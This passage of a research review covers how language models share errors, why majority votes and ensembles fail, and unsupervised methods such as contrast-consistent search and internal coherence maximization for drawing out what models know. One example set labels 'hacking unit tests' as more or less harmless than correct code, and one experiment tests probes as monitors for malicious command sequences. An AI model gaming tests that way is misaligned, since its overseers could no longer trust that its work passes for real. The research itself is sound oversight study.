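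*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper's similarity measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. The adjustment is necessary because accurate models often agree just by being right.

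It's less clear why better models share more errors. Similar training may be the reason, but mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect. Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. Good models will tend to agree on the correct answer to those questions, which then counts as a shared error. These questions would make up about a fifth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, but only a twentieth for one that scores 60%.

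Some of the questions that most models miss are faulty. In *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), bioengineering experts reviewed a shuffled list of 40 multiple-choice questions. Half were the hardest for a set of 21 models, with at most three models answering each correctly, and all 21 models had answered the other half correctly. The experts recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest, often because the wording was ambiguous or more than one answer was defensible. The review covered only these extremes, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of all shared errors come from faulty questions.

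The random baseline has problems too, because models may favor certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) replaces it with a comparison that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answer letters. All four models it tested missed six of the 46 questions taken from GPQA, a graduate science benchmark. With so few questions, the evidence that the models chose the same wrong options is only suggestive, and one comparison had just 12 questions that both models missed.

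Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. This overrated models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models stronger than the judge.

### Agreement when there is nothing to know

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran a control experiment to see whether models agree even without shared knowledge. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each with a random string of 32 characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa:

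κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they chose independently, each with its own letter frequencies. Kappa was as high as 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally often, this means they agree on 51% of the strings instead of the expected 25%.

Kappa already corrects for letter frequencies, so a shared preference for C would not raise it. The models must be responding to particular strings in similar ways. They might, for example, tend to choose a letter that occurs in the string. Any given letter appears, in upper or lower case, in about half of random strings this long.

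Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from shared biases in the models' weights rather than shared knowledge. They are right about random strings, but the experiment doesn't measure how many errors on real questions come from those biases. A model that has some relevant knowledge may rely on them much less. The 0.35 figure is also the maximum over pairs, so it overstates the typical agreement.

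On real benchmarks, models can seem to lack the same knowledge when they only prefer the same answer letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that if models favor A, they will tend to be right together when the answer is A and wrong together otherwise. Shared random seeds and shared example questions in the prompt can also make errors correlate. Shuffling the options separately for each model would help distinguish letter preferences from beliefs about the answer.

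### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Numerical estimates might avoid the problem of shared errors, because one model may guess too high and another too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

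They divided the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c is the additional error it makes on that question in every sample, and u is the error that varies from sample to sample. Averaging many samples shrinks u but leaves μ and c unchanged.

For the median model, c accounts for 90.6% of the variance in error. At that value, the formula for the effective number gives 30 samples the weight of 1.1 independent samples. The error of a team of 30 samples was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single sample. If the samples had been unbiased on each question, it would have been 74% to 79% lower.

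On any given question, the samples behaved like independent draws. Their deviations from the model's average error on that question were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But the samples varied around the wrong value, so drawing more of them could not help much. This is the numerical equivalent of self-consistency converging on a model's most frequent answer.

Combining answers from different models worked somewhat better. Single answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with groups of samples from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a group of samples from the most accurate model. The average accuracy of a mixture's members predicted its error almost perfectly, while the correlation between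 their errors predicted very little.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which skewed their estimates toward about a million. This bias accounts for only 17% of the variance in c. Mistakes in the answer key also seem to be a minor cause. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by about 5%.

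Letting the models see each other's answers made them agree more without making them much more accurate. After three rounds of debate in teams of five copies of one model, the spread of answers had fallen by 93% and the variance of c by 0.9%. These results come from fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so stronger reasoning models might behave differently.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

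A benchmark from October 2026 illustrates the gap between a vote and an oracle score. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90.5%.

| | The 15 models | 15 independent guessers, on average |
|---|---|---|
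| Average member | 74.6% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% | 25% |
| At least one right | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The guessers know nothing, yet their oracle score is slightly higher than the models' 98.4%. Each guesser misses a question with probability 3/4, so all 15 miss it with probability (3/4)¹⁵, or about 1.3%, and at least one is right the other 98.7% of the time. The models' score therefore doesn't establish what Manrique and colleagues take it to indicate, that the collective "knows" the answer but no unsupervised rule can recover it.

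The models average 74.6%, so they clearly aren't guessing, but even guessing would be expected to produce an oracle score this high. The score therefore isn't evidence that the models know the answers to the questions the vote gets wrong. If anything, it is surprisingly low for models this accurate. If the 15 models erred independently at their actual accuracies, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be less than one in a billion, but they all missed five of the 305.

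The published counts reveal more about the questions that the vote lost. A score of 84.3% means that it got 48 questions wrong. These can be divided as follows:

- On 5 questions, no model was right.
- On 22 questions, between one and three models were right. At least 12 were wrong, so with only three wrong options, one of those options must have had four or more votes and beaten the right answer.
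- On the other 21 questions, between four and seven models were right. Eight right votes would have been a majority.

Fifteen models guessing at random would average 3.75 right answers per question. On 27 of the 48 lost questions, fewer models than that were right. A single right answer on such a question might reflect expertise, but it could easily be luck. The 21 questions where a larger minority was right are more promising for finding knowledge lost in the vote.

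Some of the hardest questions were not fair tests of knowledge. Two asked about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. All 15 models got one of these wrong, and only one model got the other right. Another question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others depended on a ruling issued after the models were trained or on a disputed legal doctrine. Models also tended to choose a specific option over "both" or "none of the above".

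Manrique and colleagues also find that models that answer a question incorrectly choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and they describe these errors as shared misconceptions. The chance baseline for this figure may be well above the 33% suggested by a random choice among three wrong options. If the figure is the share of erring models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% when only one model errs, and it averages 67% when two models choose wrong options at random. The errors are probably still more concentrated than chance would predict, but by less than a comparison with 33% would suggest.

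The conclusion that voting "does not help" depends on what the vote is compared with. The vote scores below Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it beats 11 of the 15 models and scores almost 10 points above the average member.

The evidence covers only a plain majority vote, so it doesn't show that no unsupervised rule can recover the answers. Always following Gemini would have gained 19 questions. A method that infers reliability from agreement might have given Gemini more weight, since the four strongest models agreed closely with one another and the two weakest agreed least with the rest. Without a test, we don't know how much of the gain it would have captured.

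### Why studies disagree about voting

Voting results depend heavily on the answer format. Wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can scatter over many values, which makes it easier for the right answer to get the most votes, whereas all wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same.

Let p be the share of the votes that are right, and let c now be the share of the wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The right answer wins if p is greater than c(1 − p), or equivalently if

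p > c / (1 + c)

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured c on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and AIME. They took 200 samples for each of 128 problems per set, then looked at the problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong.

| Type of question | Wrong votes for the most popular wrong answer | Share of votes the right answer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 100% | 50% |
| MATH, when a wrong answer won | 65–87% | 39–47% |
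| AIME, when a wrong answer won | 20–63% | 17–39% |
| Four options, errors spread evenly | 33% | 25% |

The MATH and AIME ranges probably overstate how concentrated errors usually are, because a wrong answer is more likely to win when the errors cluster on it. Even so, on some AIME problems less than a fifth of the votes would be enough to win.

For models of a given accuracy, yes/no questions are the least favorable setting for polling, because the right answer needs more than half of the votes. (Models may start from a higher accuracy on such questions, though, since guessing is right half the time.) Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favorable setting, and treat their negative results there as strong evidence against aggregation in general. Because of the majority requirement, however, their finding that none of five rules consistently beat a majority vote on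 these questions is compatible with Liu's gains from panels in mathematics.

Answer format can also change which facts a model gets right. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. A model might answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly but fail on "What is the capital of France?" Comparing votes on the two kinds of question therefore reflects both this difference in accuracy and the difference in how errors scatter.

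When several models erred on a MATH question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Liu describes a physics problem that four models answered with 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key gave 3,536. The models had all set up the acceleration phase the same way, so their agreement came from a shared assumption rather than separate arithmetic errors.

### Whether voting in mathematics needs a verifier

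Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that aggregation works in mathematics because verifiers, such as proof checkers, can check proposed answers and filter out the wrong ones, "not because agreement signals truth". But self-consistency uses no verifier, and researchers need the answer key only to score the result.

Their data fit this better than their explanation does. Without any filtering, a model's most frequent answer was right on 74% to 96% of the MATH problems, depending on the model. These figures alone don't show that voting improves on a single sample, but Liu's comparison shows that counting answers from different models can improve on one model's own vote, again without a verifier. In mathematics, agreement can be good evidence that an answer is right if the errors are spread across many different wrong answers.

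A verifier can find a right answer that only a minority of samples give. If 10 of 200 samples are right and 150 agree on a wrong answer, a vote fails but a perfect verifier succeeds. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that once models converge on a wrong answer, nothing correct is left for the verifier to find, but that's true only if none of the samples is right. Their MATH data come from problems where the most frequent answer was wrong, so a less frequent answer may have been right.

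### When a minority is right

On the Colombian benchmark, the vote gave the wrong answer to 48 questions. On 5 of them, every model was wrong, so no rule for selecting among the models' answers could have got them right. On the other 43, a minority of models was right but outvoted, and a better rule would need some way to distinguish the minority's correct answer from the others.

Near-duplicate models can outvote the rest of a panel. Five models from one family with an error correlation of 0.9 cast five votes but count as only 1.1 independent models. One simple remedy, used in *Hidden Clones* (2026), is to take a vote within each family and then give each family one vote. This requires knowing only which models belong to each family, so it needs no answer key. It helps most when one large family dominates the panel, and its theoretical advantage disappears when all the families are the same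 size.

But a model's family is an imperfect guide to which models share its errors. On the Colombian questions, Manrique and colleagues found that models clustered more by ability than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Fermi experiment, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a developer had an effect, but on Helm it was much smaller than the effect of accuracy.

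Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used labeled questions to test whether a panel's forecasts contained information that a simple average missed. Fifteen models estimated the probability that statements from a prediction market would turn out true. The main test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training data ended. Douven scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

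The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, where lower is better. Douven trained two other methods on 160 earlier questions with known outcomes, and both did better. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. But answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which beats both the plain average and the neural network. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

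Some evidence suggests that the trained methods also extracted information. The probability that a true statement received a higher forecast than a false one rose from 0.498 for the plain average, about chance, to 0.633 for the regression and 0.657 for the network. Correcting overconfidence in the average would not have changed how it ranked the statements. With only 94 questions, the regression's result is about two standard errors above chance.

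The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven finds that the size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the relationship is real, even an inaccurate model can be useful when its errors differ from the other models' errors. Douven needed known outcomes to learn these weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a method without labels could find them.

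## Using coherence and activations instead of votes

When every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, detecting the mistake requires information beyond those answers. One possible source is a model's activations. Another is coherence, meaning how well a model's answers to many questions fit together. If a model accepts both a statement and its negation, it has made a mistake, and we can detect this without knowing the correct answer. Most of this research examines one model at a time, so it usually compares its methods with that model's own answer or a vote among its samples, rather than a panel's vote.

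### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, answers yes/no questions from activations alone:

1. Write each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other false, and nobody needs to know which.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last word.
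3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small function that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimizes the average of

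(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. A probe that rates both versions as likely, at 0.9 and 0.8, has a loss of 1.13.

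The final answer is yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5. But the method has the same sign problem as agreement between models, because nothing in the loss says which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and reported the better one, which uses the answer key. (They also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.)

They tested six models on ten datasets, each with equal numbers of the two answers. The averages below leave out T0 because it had been trained on nine of the datasets.

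| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 62.8 |
| The model's own answer, adjusted to choose each option half the time | 67.2 |
| Top principal component of the activation differences | 70.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression on the activations, trained with correct labels | 83.7 |

CCS is 4.0 points more accurate than the adjusted answers, about a quarter of the gain that correct labels would give. Well over half of the 4.0 points comes from one model, T5, where accuracy rises from 58.8% to 71.5%. The other four models gain just under 2 points on average.

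A separate experiment, which comes closer to testing for latent knowledge, put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The difference could reflect knowledge that the output conceals, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have handled an unusual prompt badly. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. With those from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

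The principal component in the table is the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. Finding it uses neither of the two losses, yet it accounts for 2.9 of the 4.0 points gained. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the paired statements rather than from the requirement that probabilities be consistent.

### Many features are consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the losses without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The probabilities always add up to 1 and leave no uncertainty, so the loss is zero even though the probe's outputs depend only on the letter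 count.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any desired set of answers, one can replace each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the probe disagrees with those answers. The total loss stays the same if it uses a symmetric version of the confidence loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training will find them. A weighted sum of activations can't determine whether a letter count is even unless the activations already represent that fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the methods find in practice, mainly using DeepMind's language model Chinchilla-70B.

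In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The unsupervised methods then classified the reviews as positive or negative with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. The principal-component method, a clustering method and many of the CCS probes instead separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This failure is less clear than it seems because the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers and ended with "I think it is", so a model that predicts text well should expect her answer to come next. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice.

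A subtler version left out Alice's opinion on the current question. Earlier examples showed her classifying texts correctly except for those about companies, which she misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half reproduced her errors on companies, while the rest gave the right topic. The principal-component and clustering methods mostly still gave the right topic.

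Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods failed to identify which feature represented them. The cartel of classifiers described by Parisi and colleagues causes the same problem, because an unsupervised method finds the strongest shared pattern, whatever its source.

Further logical constraints might not help. To predict what astrologers or members of a political party will write, a model benefits from representing what they believe, and a feature such as "true according to astrologers" also gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. This is another form of Christiano and colleagues' human simulator. Burns has replied that there may be few such features, so that one could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there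 to be far too many for that.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks the method as an eigenvalue problem. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth, though the loss alone can't justify that interpretation.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. It searches for a set of true/false labels D with a high score

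U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of inconsistencies

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the model reads all the other examples with their labels, and P is the probability it then gives to the label yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model can recognize. Labeling everything "true" also makes each label easy to predict, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

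Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label them, but only four have no contradictions. Two of the four mix the concepts, for example by favoring both honesty and test hacking, which makes the labels hard to predict from one another. The remaining two are exact opposites. The model assigns a higher probability to the one that favors honesty and correct code because it has learned what "harmless" means. The wording of the task helps with the sign problem, which CCS leaves open.

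Checking every possible labeling would take too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labeled examples.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the conflicting pair and keep the best.
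5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search.
6. Repeat from step 2.

With the published settings, α starts at 50 and T at 10. If the model is 90% sure of a new label, adding that label lowers the score by 5.3, unless the label also makes others easier to predict. The search accepts such a drop 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% of the time at the thousandth. The search therefore mostly adds labels later on that the model is almost certain about or that help it predict the others.

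The researchers then trained the model on the resulting labels or put them in its prompt. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. For the other tasks, they used Llama 3.1 70B to spot false answers in TruthfulQA, choose the more helpful and harmless response in Alpaca, and guess which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
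|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Majority vote of ten GPT-4o samples | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| CCS probe, without further training | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

ICM comes within about a point of correct labels on the three tasks that have them, and it beats labels chosen by a vote among GPT-4o samples on all four tasks. Without any examples, the base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. On the task of identifying an author's gender, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so imitating their labels couldn't have produced ICM's result.

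ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing, since labels can be perfectly coherent under some other idea of quality.

They also used a variant to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. The variant labeled 5,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train a reward model that scores responses during further training. When scored by another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, the assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Among the reward models trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets, the human-supervised model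 scored 66%, while most of the others were near chance.

### Where the gain comes from

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the same datasets to test much simpler methods, none of which calculates mutual predictability.

The simplest approach puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. These labels contain no information about which answers are right, but they show the model what kind of task it faces. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy within a point of that achieved with correctly labeled examples. Four raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on GSM8K reached at most about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with 16 correct ones.

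Another method enforces consistency. If the model accepts two conflicting answers as true, the method keeps only the one the model is more confident about marked as true. Training on the model's initial judgments, corrected this way, almost matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples without help, then labels more with the first ones in its prompt. On the gender task, one round worked as well as prompting with correctly labeled examples. Shrivastava and colleagues came close to ICM's published results on several datasets by combining bootstrapping with consistency or a preference for confident answers.

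A large part of ICM's gain probably comes from teaching a base model what it should do and removing obvious contradictions. The variant used to train Claude 4 Sonnet supports this, because it bootstraps and enforces consistency without the score-based search. It labels all the data, trains the model on part of it, relabels the rest, and resolves conflicts by keeping the most confident answer.

This still counts as recovering latent knowledge, but much of what the base model lacked was an understanding of the task. Models trained as assistants already understand tasks better, so they may have less to gain. Wen and colleagues did find that ICM beat chat models prompted without examples, but training on a dataset's own questions also teaches its conventions, and the chat models got no such training.

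*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, suggests why the methods perform alike. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways to increase the same quantity, the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to its behavior across many contexts. It proves that this works when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. If the model has learned a common human misconception, the coherent answer may be that misconception.

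The consistency rule has an additional problem on TruthfulQA, where, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, it groups answers that have the same label in the answer key. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't its country's seat of government, and one group contains only false answers. If the model classifies one of them as false, the rule marks the others false too.

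With five answers in a group, the rule reduces 32 possible labelings to two. If the model judged each answer independently and was right 70% of the time, a majority vote within the group would label all five correctly 84% of the time. That gain would come from the structure of the answer key. But the leak can't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule reduced TruthfulQA accuracy only moderately.

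Shrivastava and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the method had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

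The comparison isn't perfectly fair to ICM, since its published scores came from a prompt with a stray space at the end. Llama models tend to predict a number after such a space, and removing it improved the simple baselines. ICM also takes a lot of compute. Each step runs the model once for every example that already has a label, so labeling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs.

With over ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved performance by about 10 points, while the simple unsupervised baselines improved less, stayed flat or fell to between 50% and 55%. Matching correct labels on a few thousand examples therefore doesn't mean that a method has recovered everything the model could learn to state. The comparison didn't include ICM on the larger sets.

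### Tests with more realistic data

Benchmarks like these have clear answers and roughly balanced labels, and truth is usually the most obvious thing to look for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, the principal-component method and bootstrapping, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM because it takes much less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy.

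They first added distracting features to pairs of GSM8K solutions. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. The size of the loss evidently depends on how prominent the feature is to the model.

The methods failed in similar ways on existing datasets with nothing added. LIAR contains political statements whose accuracy is unrelated to their political leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, almost every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, prompts about sexual explicitness mostly produced labels that matched general toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

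Unbalanced data should be a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the effect of the last word. On GSM8K, training only on correct solutions made CCS worse, but training only on incorrect ones didn't, although the same argument applies.

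The researchers also tried to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training mostly on safe ones, as a real monitoring system might have to. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe training data, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one.

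Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method should give the value judgments scores near the middle of its scale. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the GSM8K solutions. This share is 50% if scores vary equally within both kinds of claim and approaches 100% if they vary almost only among the GSM8K solutions. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the GSM8K solutions well. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal statements as correct.

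The CCS and principal-component results are optimistic because the researchers made two choices that require labels. They chose the direction of each unsupervised probe by its test score, so a probe that ranked only 40% of pairs correctly would be reversed and count as 60%. They also chose the model layer by CCS's performance on ordinary GSM8K. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this help.

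### A vote among probes

The most prominent feature may be the wrong one, and a less prominent one may track the truth. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 predictors from the same model, either random probes or the leading principal components. Each predictor scores every example, and the ensemble takes a weighted sum of the scores.

Consensus weighting adds predictors to an ensemble one at a time. A predictor gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This is essentially a vote among probes instead of models, with no estimate of which probes are reliable.

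Such a vote can fail when truth is unrelated to the dominant feature. Suppose the first few predictors on LIAR track political leaning. A predictor that tracks factual correctness will agree with them on about half of the examples, so whether it gets a weight of 1 or −1 is a matter of chance. Several good predictors can then cancel one another out.

The alternative uses labels from the easy number-comparison task and gives each predictor a weight that grows exponentially with its accuracy on that task. A predictor that ranks 90% of the easy pairs correctly gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. This avoids the consensus problem only if the features that matter for comparing numbers also matter for the harder task.

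On LIAR, ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose answers matched correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. On Civil Comments, these ensembles didn't avoid the distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembling helps with some features but not reliably. Rescaling the predictors so their scores varied equally reduced accuracy in the test with the professor. A normalization method that other researchers designed to remove distracting features didn't help appreciably either.

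### Choosing among sampled answers

Self-consistency counts how many of a model's samples reach each answer. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, also compare the activations behind those samples. They record the activations just before the model states its choice, and give each answer the score

λ · (average similarity of its samples' activations) + (1 − λ) · (its share of the samples)

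The idea is that a model with a sound reason for an answer will be in a similar internal state each time it gives that answer. Suppose seven of twelve samples choose B, with a similarity of 0.6 between their internal states, and five choose A, with a similarity of 0.9. If similarity has a weight of λ = 0.4 and vote share has the remaining 0.6, B scores 0.59 and A scores 0.61, so A wins despite having fewer votes.

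Jiang and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets, with six or twelve samples per question. One version of the method compares raw activations. A "sparse" version first uses another network to break them down into more interpretable features. A control uses an external model, instead of activations, to judge whether the written responses support one another. The table shows the accuracy of self-consistency and the gains over it in percentage points.

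| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (%) | 52.9 | 44.7 | 48.6 | 52.3 |
| Text comparison | +1.06 | +0.84 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
| Raw activations | +1.84 | +0.89 | +1.32 | +0.76 |
| Sparse activations | +1.73 | +1.10 | +1.40 | +0.89 |

These figures cover only the questions on which a model's samples disagreed. If those questions made up half of a dataset, a gain of 1.84 points would become 0.92 over the whole dataset. The researchers also used the correct answers to half of the questions to choose λ and the layer, so the method as tested isn't unsupervised.

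Comparing the text alone, without activations, provides more than half of the gain for every model, and the better activation version adds only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Some of the rest may come from breaking ties. Ties are common with six samples, and self-consistency settled them arbitrarily by taking the last answer. Even a weak signal would do better than that, and the gains were indeed larger with six samples than with twelve.

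It is also unclear whether coherent reasoning explains the improvement. Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 which of two similarly sized groups of responses was more coherent. With sparse activations, their method picked the same group as DeepSeek-R1 82% to 99% of the time, but with raw activations the agreement was often close to chance. Yet both versions improved accuracy by about the same amount. If coherence as DeepSeek-R1 judged it explained the improvement, the sparse version should have gained much more.

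The method can select a minority answer, but only if the model sampled it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently mistaken model may also have consistent activations. In that case, the similarity between activations adds support to the wrong answer.

### From one model to a panel

Burns and colleagues tested their method on six models, but they trained probes for each model separately and didn't combine what the models know. Jiang and colleagues also compared samples only within a model. Their measure of activation similarity can't be applied directly across a panel of models, because different models generally have activation vectors of different sizes, and the same position in two models' vectors needn't represent the same thing. Their text comparison can be used across models.

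A panel could instead run a probe on each model and vote on the results. This might recover answers that the models represent internally but don't output. It would also be open to a new kind of shared error, since a professor's opinion in the prompt could lead every probe to track that opinion instead of the answer. If most probes did this, their agreement would make the wrong feature look reliable.

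Among the work discussed here, *FUSE* (2026) comes closest to a method for several models. It combines the scores that several verifiers give candidate solutions, without using labeled data. On one collection of verifier scores, it outperformed Dawid-Skene and an extension of it that allows for some dependence between verifiers, as well as a method that assumes bell-shaped score distributions. But its inputs are the verifiers' scores, so it extends the approach of inferring reliability from agreement and doesn't test whether using several models' activations would help.

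## Training a model on the panel's answers

Internal coherence maximization ends by training a model on the labels it has found, and a model can also be trained on labels from a vote. The data-processing limit applies to these labels too, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for rewards based on a majority vote. But the model trained on the labels adds knowledge from its earlier training, so it can be more accurate than the vote.

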